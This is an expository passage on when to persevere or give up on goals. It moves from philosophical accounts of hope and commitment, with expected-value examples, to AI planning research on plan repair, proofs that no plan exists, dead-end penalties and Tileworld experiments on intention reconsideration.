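Another of Radoilska's cases suggests that some people need a high threshold for the goal and a low one for the plan. Mr Miller, a chief executive, was taking a drug that makes drinking alcohol unpleasant. He stopped taking it a month before he retired, against his psychiatrist's advice, so that he could enjoy his farewell party. He was sure that drinking would no longer be a problem, but he relapsed. Radoilska stresses how quickly he then despaired, but before the party he also seems to have paid too little attention to a warning about his plan.

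### Hope without better odds

*Hope as a Source of Grit* (Rioux, 2022) describes two aspiring novelists, Gabriel and Jules, whose manuscripts have been rejected by the same six publishers. They want success equally and agree that it is unlikely, but Jules gives up while Gabriel revises his manuscript and sends it out again. A difference in evidential thresholds can't explain why they respond differently, because they have the same estimate of their chances.

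Rioux's explanation is that Gabriel is hopeful, meaning that he pays more attention to how good success would be than to how unlikely it is. He therefore gives more weight to the best outcome when he decides what to do. Rioux uses a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak, which allows rational people to differ in how they weigh risks.

In Rioux's example, persevering has three possible results. Gabriel has a ¼ chance of becoming a novelist (A), a ¼ chance of ending up poor (B) and a ½ chance of ending up very poor (C). If u is the value of each result, the ordinary expected value is

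u(C) + ½[u(B) − u(C)] + ¼[u(A) − u(B)].

He gets at least C whatever happens, at least B half the time, and A a quarter of the time. Buchak's theory replaces the probabilities ½ and ¼ with r(½) and r(¼), where r represents the person's attitude to risk. Suppose A is worth 100, B 20 and C 0, and giving up leads to an ordinary job worth 40.

| Attitude to risk | Value of persevering | Decision |
|---|---|---|
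| Cautious, r(p) = p² | 10 | Take the job |
| Neutral, r(p) = p | 30 | Take the job |
| Hopeful, r(p) = √p | 54 | Persevere |

Morton and Paul object that accounts of grit based on hope require people to keep "two sets of books", believing that success is unlikely but acting as though it were likely. They compare this to climbing a ladder one believes is unsound. The objection does not apply to Gabriel, because he uses the same odds as Jules and only weighs them differently.

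Rioux has to allow people's attitudes to risk to vary between areas of life, since someone may be hopeful about a career and cautious about a sports injury. But if those attitudes can differ for every goal, almost any decision to persevere will fit some version of the account. To explain why Gabriel persevered, one would need evidence of his attitude to risk beyond the perseverance itself. Rioux does set limits, holding that even a hopeful person should often give up when the odds are very low, and that it is unreasonable to put so much weight on one success that it undermines one's other goals.

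### Striving with a backup plan

A person can also pursue a goal while staying agnostic about success, believing neither that they will succeed nor that they will fail. Some philosophers doubt that this is real commitment. But a student who moves across the country for a PhD and turns down jobs that would prevent her from finishing does much more than someone who buys a lottery ticket and waits.

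Agnosticism also explains why it makes sense to have a backup plan. If the student firmly believed that she would finish, it would be a waste to spend much money or time preparing for failure. If she is agnostic, she can prepare for both outcomes. She still has to take active steps towards the PhD, while the backup only requires her to keep a good alternative open.

Suppose that for a cost of 5 she can keep up a teaching qualification, which would make a failed PhD worth 30 instead of nothing. If p is her chance of finishing, staying is now worth

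100p + 30(1 − p) − 5 = 25 + 70p.

If p is above 0.41, this is more than the 54 she would get from law. Without the backup, p had to be above 0.54. She can therefore stay after her first setback, when her estimate of p is 0.50, without being more optimistic than the observer.

A backup can also take time away from the main goal. In this example, staying is no longer worthwhile if the extra work pushes her chance of finishing below 41 percent. People with no savings or family to fall back on most need a backup plan, but they are often the least able to afford one.

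### What an ordinary expected-value calculation leaves for commitment

Morton and Paul argue that commitment must do more than make staying more valuable, because a large enough loss of confidence would outweigh any added value. This is true, but enough evidence would also overcome a higher threshold. Ordinary switching costs already give the student some reason to stay. If they reduce the value of switching to law by 10, to 44, she should stay after the first setback and leave after the second. Work she has already done can also count in favour of staying, but only because it leaves her with less to do.

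The calculation that favored leaving after one setback was also short-sighted, because it assumed that she had to choose between leaving now and staying to the end. She could stay a little longer and then decide. Suppose a summer research project would reduce her payoff by 5, and its outcome has a four-in-five chance of correctly predicting whether she will finish. If the project goes well, she stays. Otherwise, she goes into law. The following figures leave out the switching cost and the backup plan.

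| Setbacks so far | Chance of finishing | Value of staying to the end | Value of doing the project, then deciding | Value of leaving now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 50 | 62 | 54 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 40 | 57 | 54 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 31 | 53 | 54 |

She should do the project after one or two setbacks and leave after three. Like the committed student in the earlier table, she stays after one or two setbacks, but her estimate has followed the evidence all along. She may still leave earlier than the committed student, because she goes into law if the project goes badly. If she counted the value of waiting and also raised her threshold, she would probably stay too long.

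Quitting can also provide information. Mario Juarez-Garcia argues in *Giving Up* (2026) that people learn about their abilities and passions by trying goals and abandoning them, and that they couldn't learn this by reflection alone. In a post about the article, he says he joined a band as a teenager and found out he wasn't a great songwriter. The value of such discoveries should count in favour of quitting, especially for someone who has tried few alternatives.

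Commitment can still matter when the evidence supports a range of estimates. If any estimate between 0.45 and 0.60 is reasonable after the first setback, then staying to the end is worth between 45 and 60, and the student can't tell whether that is better than law. It could then be reasonable for her to stay because she has committed to the PhD, provided she has no easy way to learn more.

A higher threshold for quitting can also help people whose confidence is unstable. A rejection may seem more damning on the day it arrives than it will a month later, and a student who reassesses her plan that evening may quit because of her mood. A higher threshold would protect her, but so would a rule against deciding in the same week as a rejection.

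## How planning programs repair plans and prove that none exists

A graduate student can't list every route to a PhD and check each one. For simpler goals, a planning program can come close to doing that, provided someone has described the situation and the available actions in full. The standard form for such a description is the *classical planning task*, which has four parts:

- *Facts* that are either true or false, such as "Junior is in London". A *state* is the set of facts that are true at one moment.
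- *Actions*. Each has preconditions that must be true before the agent can take it, an add list of facts it makes true, and a delete list of facts it makes false.
- An *initial state*.
- A *goal*, meaning the facts that must be true at the end.

Taking action a in state s leads to the state (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a). A plan is a sequence of actions that the agent can take in order from the initial state to reach a state where the goal is true. In a classical task, actions always work and nothing else changes the world, so a setback means that the task description is incomplete or wrong.

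Suppose Junior starts in Glasgow with a ticket to London and a bank card, and plans to buy his second ticket in London.

| Step | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fly to London | In Glasgow, has London ticket | In London | In Glasgow, has London ticket |
| 2. Buy a Moscow ticket | In London, has card | Has Moscow ticket | Nothing |
| 3. Fly to Moscow | In London, has Moscow ticket | In Moscow | In London, has Moscow ticket |

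### Resuming from the latest step that still works

In the early 1970s, researchers at the Stanford Research Institute had a robot that pushed boxes from room to room. One program, STRIPS, made its plans, and another, PLANEX, carried them out. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) introduced the first version of PLANEX, and *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) described a more flexible one.

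The robot's sensors could be wrong and its movements imprecise. Replanning after every step would have dealt with most of these errors, but STRIPS took about two minutes to find a plan of four steps and more than twelve to find one of seven. PLANEX needed a faster way to determine how much of the old plan was still usable.

The solution was to store each plan in a *triangle table*, which records what every step needs and where it comes from. This is a simplified table for Junior's plan:

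| | True at the start | Added by step 1 | Added by step 2 | Added by step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 needs | In Glasgow, has London ticket | | | |
| Step 2 needs | Has card | In London | | |
| Step 3 needs | | In London | Has Moscow ticket | |
| The goal needs | | | | In Moscow |

Each step has a *kernel*, which contains everything that the rest of the plan needs but won't produce. The kernel of step 2 consists of the entries in its row and all the rows below it, in the columns for the start and step 1. These entries are "has card" and "in London". The Moscow ticket isn't in the kernel, because step 2 will supply it.

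One can also calculate the kernels by working backwards from the goal. If Kᵢ is the kernel of step i in a plan of n steps, then Kₙ₊₁ is the goal and

Kᵢ = pre(aᵢ) ∪ (Kᵢ₊₁ − add(aᵢ)).

After every action, PLANEX checks the kernels in reverse order, starting with the goal, and resumes from the latest step whose kernel is true. If the goal is true, it stops. If no kernel is true, it sends the problem back to STRIPS.

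| What Junior finds | Latest true kernel | What PLANEX would do |
|---|---|---|
| He missed the first flight, but his ticket is still valid | Step 1 | Fly to London |
| He bought the Moscow ticket and lost it | Step 2 | Buy another |
| A colleague meets him in London with a spare ticket | Step 3 | Skip the purchase and fly |
| He has lost both the ticket and his card | None | Ask for a new plan |

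The same rule covers retrying a step, going back to an earlier one and skipping one that is no longer necessary. PLANEX could also change the details of a step, because the stored plan had variables in place of particular rooms and doors. If the robot found the door between the second and third rooms locked, it might be able to reuse the first part of the plan to go around through a fourth room. When no kernel was true, STRIPS could usually find a few extra steps that led back to the old plan.

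PLANEX chooses its next step from the current state alone. If the ticket machine fails and Junior still has his card, the kernel of step 2 still holds, so he tries the machine again. PLANEX doesn't count failures, so he could keep trying until his card expires.

PLANEX would also fail to notice that the meeting was cancelled, because no kernel includes any fact about the meeting. A programmer could fix this by adding "the meeting is on" to the goal. No step makes that fact true, so it would belong to every kernel. Once Junior heard of the cancellation, no kernel would be true, and PLANEX would stop following the plan.

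### Repairing a plan or starting again

Some setbacks require more than going back to an earlier step. Van der Krogt and de Weerdt, in *Plan Repair as an Extension of Planning*, divide repair into removing actions and adding them. In their example, someone about to drive to a meeting finds that the car has a flat tyre. The driver could keep the plan and add steps for changing the tyre. If that would take too long, it is better to remove the drive from the plan and add a taxi ride.

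Their program uses a planner's estimate of the remaining work to decide what to remove. It first considers removing actions at the edges of the plan, such as those that depend directly on the initial state. It estimates how hard it would be to fill the gaps in each shortened plan, and tries the most promising one first. If it can't complete any of them, it removes more actions. It may eventually remove the whole plan and replan from scratch.

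Nebel and Koehler (1995) proved in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation* that fixing an old plan is not, in general, easier than making a new one. Deciding whether a classical task has a plan is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. No known method solves all such problems quickly. Nebel and Koehler showed that deciding whether some new plan keeps at least k steps of an old one is also PSPACE-complete. When k = 0, the question is whether any plan exists, so repair can't be easier than planning in the worst case.

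Nebel and Koehler proved that repairing a plan can be as hard as planning from scratch, even if the old and new goals differ by a single fact. To see why, suppose a program could always adapt a plan quickly when someone added one fact to the goal. Given a goal of 20 facts, we could start with an empty goal, which needs no actions, and add the facts one at a time. Twenty quick repairs would solve the whole task, so planning from scratch would be quick too.

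Repairing a plan can be harder than making a new one. Nebel and Koehler describe a class of tasks in which a program can find a plan quickly, but nobody knows a quick general method for finding one that keeps as much of the old plan as possible. Junior might easily find some route to Moscow but have to compare a great many to find the one that keeps the most bookings. Nebel and Koehler concluded that an agent should insist on keeping as many steps as possible only if changing them would itself cause problems, not to save planning time.

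### Why repair is often faster anyway

A worst-case proof is compatible with repair being faster on most of the tasks an agent meets. Suppose a plan has 12 steps and the agent could take any of five actions at each point. There are 5¹², or about 244 million, possible sequences. If the agent can get back on course by inserting one or two steps where it is now, a repair program has at most 5 + 25 = 30 insertions to try. If the whole plan has to change, the program tries those 30 in vain and then has to search the 244 million like any other planner. Repair saves almost all the work in the first case and adds a little in the second. (Real planners search much more cleverly than this, but the same reasoning applies.)

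Van der Krogt and de Weerdt compared repairing a plan with planning from scratch on over 250 problems, in which a planner had to move balls with a robot's grippers, deliver packages or transport things by rocket. Repair was faster in all but a few cases. On some of the gripper problems, planning from scratch found no plan within 200 seconds and the available memory. On one delivery problem, however, what remained of the old plan led the planner in the wrong direction, and it had to back out of 228 unsuccessful choices, compared with 45 when it started from scratch.

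Each problem in this collection differed from its original by only a few changes, such as a ball being in a different room. One would expect repair to do well on such problems. The results are good evidence about small setbacks, but weaker evidence about what an agent should do when half its assumptions have failed.

### Staying close to the old plan

Speed isn't the only reason to repair a plan. Other people may have approved it, or made arrangements that depend on it. Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006), in *Plan stability*, argued that a new plan should stay close to the old one for its own sake. They measured the distance between an old plan π and a new plan π′ by counting the actions that appear in only one of them:

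D(π, π′) = |π − π′| + |π′ − π|.

In their experiments, a repair program produced plans closer to the original than replanning did, and it could also be faster.

Suppose Junior is in London with a seat on the noon flight to Moscow. He plans to fly there, take the airport train and check in at a hotel, where his host will be waiting at nine. The airline cancels the flight.

| New plan | Old actions dropped | New actions added | Distance | Arrives by nine? |
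|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evening flight, airport train, hotel | 1 | 1 | 2 | No |
| Flight to Helsinki, flight to Moscow, taxi, hotel | 2 | 3 | 5 | Yes |

A repair program can find a plan close to the old one without guaranteeing that it is the closest. An ordinary planner that minimizes cost can find the closest plan if someone rewrites the task so that a plan's cost is its distance from the old plan. Reusing an action from the old plan costs 0, up to the number of times the old plan used it. Every other action costs 1, and so does each old action that the new plan leaves out. The plan with the evening flight then has a total cost of 2 and the plan through Helsinki has a total cost of 5, so the planner picks the evening flight.

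When tested with planners that guarantee an optimal plan, this approach solved more problems than replanning did after one or two random actions had disturbed the starting situation, but fewer after five. This is probably because more of the old plan is irrelevant after five actions, and trying to preserve it hinders the planner.

The closest plan may still be a bad one. The distance measure ignores prices, so the evening flight would be chosen even if it cost ten times as much. That flight would also leave Junior's host waiting in the hotel. Talamadupula, Smith and Kambhampati (2014), in *The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning*, separate three aims that researchers had often treated as interchangeable: finding any plan that works, finding one similar to the old plan, and finding one that keeps the agent's commitments to others.

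Similarity to the old plan helps when people have to check the new plan or have it explained to them. A commitment, by contrast, is usually about a result. Junior's host depends on his being at the hotel by nine and doesn't care how he gets there. Talamadupula and colleagues therefore represent commitments as *soft goals*, which the planner may leave unmet but incurs a penalty for doing so. If commitments were compulsory, a single cancelled flight could leave Junior with no acceptable plan.

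To compare the three aims fairly, researchers translated them into a form that one planner could handle and tested them on tasks in an automated warehouse. Pursuing one aim was a poor way to achieve another. An agent that reports a successful repair may therefore have preserved its list of actions but broken a promise, so someone has to decide beforehand whether the actions or the promises matter.

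### When the plan is made of tasks and subtasks

Many planners break large tasks into smaller ones until only basic actions remain, an approach called hierarchical task network (HTN) planning. They use a library of *methods*, each of which gives one way to break a task into subtasks. Junior's library might contain two methods for getting a ticket. He can queue at the machine, insert his card and collect the ticket, or go to the desk, pay a clerk and collect it there.

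Suppose he has queued and inserted his card, and the machine then breaks down. No method in his library produces the full sequence of queuing at the machine, inserting his card, going to the desk, paying and collecting the ticket, even though going to the desk seems the natural repair.

*HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (Zaidins, Goldman and colleagues, 2025) found that three recent repair programs treat such cases differently. Two, SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER, can retry the failed task with another method, so Junior would go to the desk. The third, called Rewrite, requires that the actions already taken and the new ones together form a plan that the library could have produced from the start. It would reject this repair and, if the library contained no other way to continue, treat the problem as unsolvable.

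Rewrite can also find repairs that the other programs can't. It can treat the actions already taken as the beginning of a different method, even one whose conditions were true at the start but no longer are. Zaidins and colleagues proved that IPyHOPPER can find every repair SHOPFixer can, and some that SHOPFixer can't, because IPyHOPPER checks only the conditions of individual actions, while SHOPFixer also requires the conditions of the larger tasks to be true.

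On three sets of standard test problems, Rewrite was often the slowest because it recomputed so much of the plan. IPyHOPPER's simple approach could be the fastest on small problems, while SHOPFixer's more careful analysis of dependencies helped on larger ones. For an agent deciding whether to give up, the programs' different definitions of a repair matter more than their speed. If Rewrite reports that no repair exists, that may mean only that no tidy repair exists, in which case Junior could still get his ticket at the desk.

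### Proving that no plan exists

A planner's failure to find a plan doesn't prove that none exists. The gripper problems on which the planner ran out of time or memory had solutions, as the repair method showed. Some planners can also stop before considering every possibility. One of the two systems that Nebel and Koehler tested used rules of thumb to find easy plans quickly, but it wasn't guaranteed to find a plan whenever one existed.

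A program can prove that a classical planning task has no plan because the task has a finite number of states, at most 2ⁿ for n facts. The program lists the current state, adds every state that one action can reach from a listed state, and repeats this until it finds no new states. If no listed state satisfies the goal, no plan exists.

This quickly becomes impractical. Suppose Junior is in London with a card but no visa, and the description also includes 30 items he could buy in the airport shops. The purchases alone produce 2³⁰ combinations, more than a billion, and none of them affects whether he can reach Moscow.

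A shorter proof uses a property that he can never escape. Let the property be "Junior has no visa and is not in Moscow", and suppose the airline won't let anyone board for Moscow without a visa. The proof needs three checks:

1. The property is true now.
2. No state with the property satisfies the goal.
3. Every action that Junior can take in a state with the property leads to another state with it.

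The third check is easy here because shopping doesn't produce a visa and he can't board the flight to Moscow. The three checks cover all the shopping combinations without listing any of them.

In 2017 Salomé Eriksson, Gabriele Röger and Malte Helmert showed how planners can output properties like these as *unsolvability certificates*, which a separate program checks. Anyone can test a plan by following its steps, but if a planner only reports that no plan exists, the user can't rule out a bug in the planner. With a certificate, the user needs to trust only the checker. Some unsolvable tasks have no property as short as Junior's, so a certificate can be very large.

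### What would have to be different

A certificate proves that Junior can't reach Moscow, but he would probably also like to know what is stopping him. Moritz Göbelbecker and colleagues proposed in 2010 that a planner that can't find a plan should look for an *excuse*, a small change to the initial situation that would make the task solvable. In Junior's case, the change is that he has a visa.

Some excuses are useless because they simply grant the goal, as when Junior's task is said to be solvable if he were already in Moscow. Others are correct but not very informative. If he has lost both his ticket and his card, having either would solve his problem, but the card is the better excuse because he could use it to get a ticket, and not vice versa.

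An excuse can lead to a new plan. The program may have no action for obtaining a visa, but once Junior knows that a visa is all he lacks, he can ask the consulate to reconsider or send a colleague who has one. An excuse can also expose a mistake in the description of the problem. If the planner reports that it could reach the goal if the card worked, somebody should check whether the card is in fact broken.

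### A price for giving up

The proofs so far assume that every action has a definite result. When outcomes depend on chance, a route that usually works may sometimes lead to a *dead end*, a state from which the goal is out of reach. For planners that minimize the expected cost of reaching the goal, the cost from a dead end is infinite, so any route with even a tiny risk of a dead end has an infinite expected cost. If every route has some risk, all their expected costs are infinite and the planner can't rank them.

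Andrey Kolobov, Mausam and Daniel Weld studied such problems in 2012. One of their solutions is to let the agent give up at any time by paying a fixed penalty D. The value of a state, meaning the lowest expected cost from there on, is then

V(s) = min{D, minₐ [c(a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)]}.

The second term is the cost of the best next action plus the average value of the states it may lead to. The agent continues if this sum is less than D and gives up if it is more. In a dead end, V equals D.

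Suppose Junior can take a direct flight that costs 40 and always gets him to Moscow. He can also take a connecting flight that costs 20, but one time in ten it leaves him in another city with no way to continue.

| Penalty D | Give up now | Connecting flight (20 + 0.1D) | Direct flight | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | 21.5 | 40 | Give up |
| 100 | 100 | 30 | 40 | Connecting flight |
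| 300 | 300 | 50 | 40 | Direct flight |

The penalty affects more than the decision to quit. As failure becomes more expensive, Junior also becomes more careful about which flight he takes.

Suppose that he could get from the other city to Moscow by taxi for 150. The city is no longer a dead end, but with D = 100 he would still give up there. With D = 300 he would take the taxi, and the connecting flight would cost 20 + 0.1 × 150 = 35 on average, so he should choose it over the direct one. The formula treats a goal that the agent can't reach the same as one that is too expensive to reach, and both are refuted in the sense used here.

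Someone has to choose D, and for some goals no finite value seems right. For these cases, Kolobov and colleagues considered a rule that first maximizes the chance of reaching the goal and only then minimizes cost. Junior would then always take the direct flight, however expensive. An agent following this rule would accept any increase in cost for the slightest improvement in its chances.

The formula assumes that the agent knows which state it is in. Junior would know if he were stuck in another city, but at a ticket machine that might be broken, he can't tell whether he has reached a dead end. In that case, he has to include his beliefs about the machine in the calculation, as in the rule for repeated failures.

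### Choosing a new goal

Paying the penalty ends the task, but the agent still has to do something next. In *goal-driven autonomy*, a design that dates from around 2010, an agent can replace its goal as well as its plan. Dannenhauer, Muñoz-Avila and Cox (2020), in *Expectations for agents with goal-driven autonomy*, describe a cycle of four steps:

1. *Detect a discrepancy* between what the agent expected and what it observes.
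2. *Explain* the discrepancy.
3. *Form new goals*, if the explanation calls for them.
4. *Select* which goals to pursue.

In one of their examples, a naval convoy is delivering equipment when an escort ship notices an unknown vessel. No step of the delivery has failed, so a program that only repairs plans might let the convoy continue. A goal-driven agent could send the convoy back to port, hold it while the escorts identify the vessel, or keep its original goal and replan.

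What the agent checks determines whether the cycle starts. Suppose Junior loses his card on the plane to London, and by the time he lands, the airport café has closed and his host has cancelled the meeting.

| What Junior compares with his expectations on landing | Lost card | Closed café | Cancelled meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The effects of his last action | Missed | Ignored | Missed |
| The combined effects of all his actions so far | Missed | Ignored | Missed |
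| What the rest of the plan needs | Noticed | Ignored | Missed |
| Everything in the state he predicted | Noticed | Noticed | Noticed, if his description includes it |

The third kind of check is essentially the one PLANEX made with its kernels. The fourth catches the most, but it also raises false alarms, such as one about a café unrelated to the trip. For quantities such as speed, an agent can reduce false alarms by predicting a range instead of an exact value. Dannenhauer and colleagues mention an underwater vehicle that works this way.

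Checking also takes time and energy, and may require special actions. Dannenhauer and colleagues proved that minimizing the total cost of sensing is at least as hard as classical planning. Other researchers have used simulated worlds to study how often an agent should stop to reconsider its plan.

Some agents of this kind choose among goals using fixed priorities from zero to ten, and others compare each goal's expected benefit with its cost. Dannenhauer and colleagues, who were mainly studying the checks, used a simple rule that picks the goal the agent is closest to achieving. As a general policy, this rule would encourage agents to abandon goals too early, because an easy goal is always closer than a hard one, as getting a cup of coffee is for Junior compared with reaching Moscow.

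### Proofs from a description that has just failed

The explanation step matters for proofs too, because a proof that no plan exists covers only the facts and actions in the description. In McCarthy's original story, a program given only facts about flights, tickets and cash would correctly prove from them that Junior could not reach Moscow after losing his ticket, but the proof would not take his father into account.

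After a setback, an agent looking for a proof that no plan exists has something wrong in its description of the problem. If it changes a correct statement instead of the faulty one, it can make an obstacle look like a refutation.

The message "Transaction failed" left Junior 87 percent sure that his card was bad. If his planning program records as a fact that the card is bad, it can prove that he is stuck, because he has no ticket and every way of buying one requires a working card. The proof is valid, but Junior should be only 87 percent confident in its conclusion. If the machine was at fault and the card is fine, the airline's desk will sell him a ticket.

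Suppose giving up costs him 100, walking to the desk costs 2 and the ticket costs 40. If he goes to the desk, his expected cost is 2 + 0.13 × 40 + 0.87 × 100, or about 94. This is less than 100, so he should go, even though his program has proved that going is pointless. The excuse "if only the card worked" identifies exactly what to test, so he could do better still by using the card to buy a coffee on the way.

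## When to reconsider: design proposals and simulated worlds

Junior needs a few minutes to buy a coffee to test his card, and deciding whether the test is worthwhile takes time too. The last seats to Moscow may sell in the meantime. Every agent with limited time faces this problem, because the world can change while it thinks and make its conclusions out of date.

Part of the answer, from Michael Bratman's theory of intention, is that an agent that has settled a question should normally leave it settled. In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman argues that plans suit agents with limited resources and help people organize their lives over time and with others. Once Junior has decided to fly on Tuesday, he can stop comparing trains and think about how to get to the airport, and his host can book a room for the meeting. If Junior reopened the question every hour, he would get little else done,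 and his host couldn't rely on him.

Some news should still make Junior think again. But if he examined all news carefully to see whether it deserved careful thought, he would save no time. Bratman's solution is to rely on habits and judge them by their results. If Junior's habit of ignoring fare sales serves him well overall, it is reasonable for him to ignore today's sale, even if the sale would have saved him money. Bratman thinks this kind of justification needs restrictions when applied to reflective people, but conjectures that designers of artificial planners may be able to use it without those restrictions.

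### A filter and an override

In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) turned these ideas into a design for an artificial agent. One part of the agent proposes ways to fill the gaps in its existing plans, and another proposes options when its surroundings change. A *compatibility filter* then discards every option that conflicts with the agent's plans, and the agent deliberates only about the rest.

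Whether two plans conflict depends on how detailed they are. An agent that intends to spend all its cash at lunch can still plan to buy a book afterward, because it could pay by card. If it planned to pay for the book with cash, the two plans would conflict. An agent that leaves details open therefore has fewer conflicts to resolve.

A second mechanism, the *filter override*, holds a list of conditions under which a conflicting option deserves attention anyway. If Junior plans to take the noon flight, he might ignore a slightly cheaper seat at two o'clock but stop to think about a free one. The override only makes him reconsider, and he may still decide to fly at noon.

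The override has to take much less computation than deliberation, or the agent might as well deliberate about everything. It also has to make mistakes, because if it could always pick out the options that deliberation would favour, the agent could adopt whatever the override let through and never deliberate.

Bratman and colleagues illustrate the possible mistakes with Rosie, a repair robot. Rosie sets out to fix a faulty computer display by replacing its picture tube, and brings a new tube along.

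| What Rosie finds | What it does | Does this pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast down | Reconsiders and turns it up | Yes, this is much cheaper than a new tube |
| Repairing the old tube would be slightly better | Reconsiders and repairs it | No, the comparison took more time than it was worth |
| The old tube is repairable but will probably fail again soon | Reconsiders and replaces it anyway | No, the plan stayed the same |
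| There is a spare tube of another kind, which is worse | Ignores it | Yes |
| The spare is slightly better, and comparing the two would be easy | Ignores it | No |
| The spare is slightly better, but comparing the two would delay important work | Ignores it | Yes |

Rosie can't tell which row it is in without doing the thinking it is trying to avoid, so its designer has to choose a policy for a whole class of cases. Suppose reconsidering always takes 5 units of effort, and savings are measured in the same units. If new tubes are expensive and one reconsideration in ten saves 100, the average saving is 10, so Rosie should reconsider every time, even though it will usually waste the effort. If choosing between two similar tubes saves 4 half the time, the average saving is 2, so Rosie should never stop to compare them.

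Bratman and colleagues suggest that an agent might eventually adjust its own override when it notices too much fruitless deliberation or too many missed opportunities. Fruitless deliberation is probably easier to notice than missed opportunities, because the agent never examines the options it ignores.

The override applies to plans that the agent could still carry out. When the agent comes to believe that a plan is impossible, it drops the plan. This may leave a gap in a larger plan, which the agent must fill, or an unsatisfied desire that it can return to when an opportunity arises. Bratman and colleagues left open how the agent should monitor its plans as its beliefs change.

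### Tiles, holes and points

To test such designs, Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette introduced a simulated world called Tileworld in 1990. An agent moves around a square grid, one cell at a time, pushing tiles into holes. It earns points for each hole it fills. Some cells contain obstacles, and holes appear and disappear over time. Pollack and Ringuette meant the simulation as an abstract version of a robot delivering messages around an office.

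Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* (2024), sets out the two rules that guided their agent. When it deliberates, it can rank each hole h by

score(h) / [dist(a, h) + Σ 2 × dist(h, tᵢ)],

where dist(a, h) is the agent's distance from the hole, and the sum covers the tiles tᵢ needed to fill it. The override uses only the points. It lets a new hole through if that hole is worth more than the current one by a margin greater than v.

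Suppose v is 2 and the agent is heading for the six-point hole in the following table.

| Hole | Distance from the agent | Distance of its two tiles from the hole | Rank | Does the override let it through? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current, 6 points | 4 | 1 and 2 | 0.6 | |
| New, 9 points | 10 | 5 and 5 | 0.3 | Yes, it is worth 3 more |
| New, 7 points | 1 | 1 and 1 | 1.4 | No, it is worth only 1 more |

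The agent stops to consider the nine-point hole and rejects it, but ignores the seven-point hole, which it would have preferred. With a lower v, it would have considered the seven-point hole too, but it would also have stopped more often. If v is minus infinity, the agent deliberates about everything.

### Bold and cautious agents

In 1991 David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a simplified Tileworld to compare agents that reconsider at fixed intervals. A *cautious* agent reconsiders at every tick of the clock, a *bold* agent only after it has finished its current plan, and others fall in between. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because they wasted no time on reopening decisions. Cautious agents did better when it changed very fast. (Cariani objects to the word "bold" for agents that never change their minds, and calls them stubborn.)

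Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (2001), ran a later version of these experiments. Their grid was 20 cells wide, and the agent could also move diagonally. It filled a hole by walking to it and scored 10 points for each one. They ran 25 trials of 15,000 time steps for each setting. Their main measure was *effectiveness*, the agent's score divided by the highest score possible in principle.

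They varied the world's rate of change relative to the agent, or *dynamism*, from 1 to 80. At a dynamism of 28, the world's clock ticks 28 times for each step the agent takes. A hole lasts between 240 and 960 ticks, and a new one appears every 60 to 240 ticks.

| Dynamism | How long a hole lasts, in agent steps | Time between new holes, in agent steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 to 960 | 60 to 240 |
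| 28 | 9 to 34 | 2 to 9 |
| 80 | 3 to 12 | 0.75 to 3 |

When planning took no time, the bold agent was more effective up to a dynamism of about 28, and the cautious agent was more effective above that. At a dynamism of 28, the shortest-lived holes last about nine steps, roughly the average distance between two cells on the grid. A bold agent crossing the grid will therefore sometimes arrive after its hole has gone. It is less clear why the bold agent did better in slow worlds, since replanning was free. Schut and Wooldridge say only that sticking to a plan makes sense when the world is unlikely to change much.

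They also varied the time needed to form a plan, from zero to four time steps. The cautious agent's performance fell most as planning became slower, because it makes a new plan before every step. When planning takes four time steps, a bold agent reaches a hole nine steps away in 4 + 9 = 13 time steps, while a cautious agent needs 9 × (4 + 1) = 45, which is longer than any hole lasts at a dynamism of 28.

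Pollack, in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, tested commitment in a version of Tileworld that gave the agent more to think about. The agent had to keep itself fueled, could stockpile tiles, and earned extra points for matching a tile's shape to the hole. It could carry several tiles at once, but this used fuel faster. Pollack compared 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of 80,000 ticks for each combination.

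The most committed agent scored significantly higher than the least committed one at nine of the 11 rates. At the slowest rate, the scores varied too much to show a clear difference, and at the fastest rate both agents failed at nearly everything. The advantage of commitment grew as the world sped up and then shrank, but it never became a disadvantage.

Pollack attributes this pattern to two effects that grow with the rate of change. When the world changes faster, the agent meets more options and has less time to consider them, so ignoring most of them saves more. But it also completes a smaller share of its tasks, so each opportunity it wrongly ignores matters more.

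Pollack's results seem to conflict with those of Kinny and Georgeff, whose cautious agents did best in the fastest worlds. This is probably because the experiments differed in how long thinking took and what commitment meant. Pollack's agent had harder decisions to make, so frequent deliberation would have slowed it more. Its override could also let it consider options that seemed important, whereas a bold agent reconsiders only at the end of a plan. Both sets of experiments indicate that commitment is more valuable when thinking is slow, but they don't establish a particular speed at which an agent should become cautious.

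### Letting the agent choose

Kinny and Georgeff's bold and cautious agents both follow policies that their designers fixed in advance. Schut, Wooldridge and Simon Parsons wanted an agent to choose for itself whether to reconsider. In *Robots with the Best of Intentions*, Parsons, Pettersson and colleagues (1999) describe an agent as optimal if it deliberates exactly when doing so would change its intentions. By that standard, Rosie was right to compare repairing the old tube with replacing it, even though the comparison wasn't worth the time it took.

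Schut and Wooldridge's 2001 model also accounts for the time deliberation takes. They adapted a method by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald that treats deliberation as one more action the agent could take. Its value is the expected improvement in what the agent does next, minus what the agent loses by taking time to think. The agent deliberates if this value is positive and otherwise carries on with its plan.

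The agent can't calculate the improvement exactly without deliberating, so it needs an estimate. In Tileworld, Schut and Wooldridge's agent reconsiders when

D > A / N,

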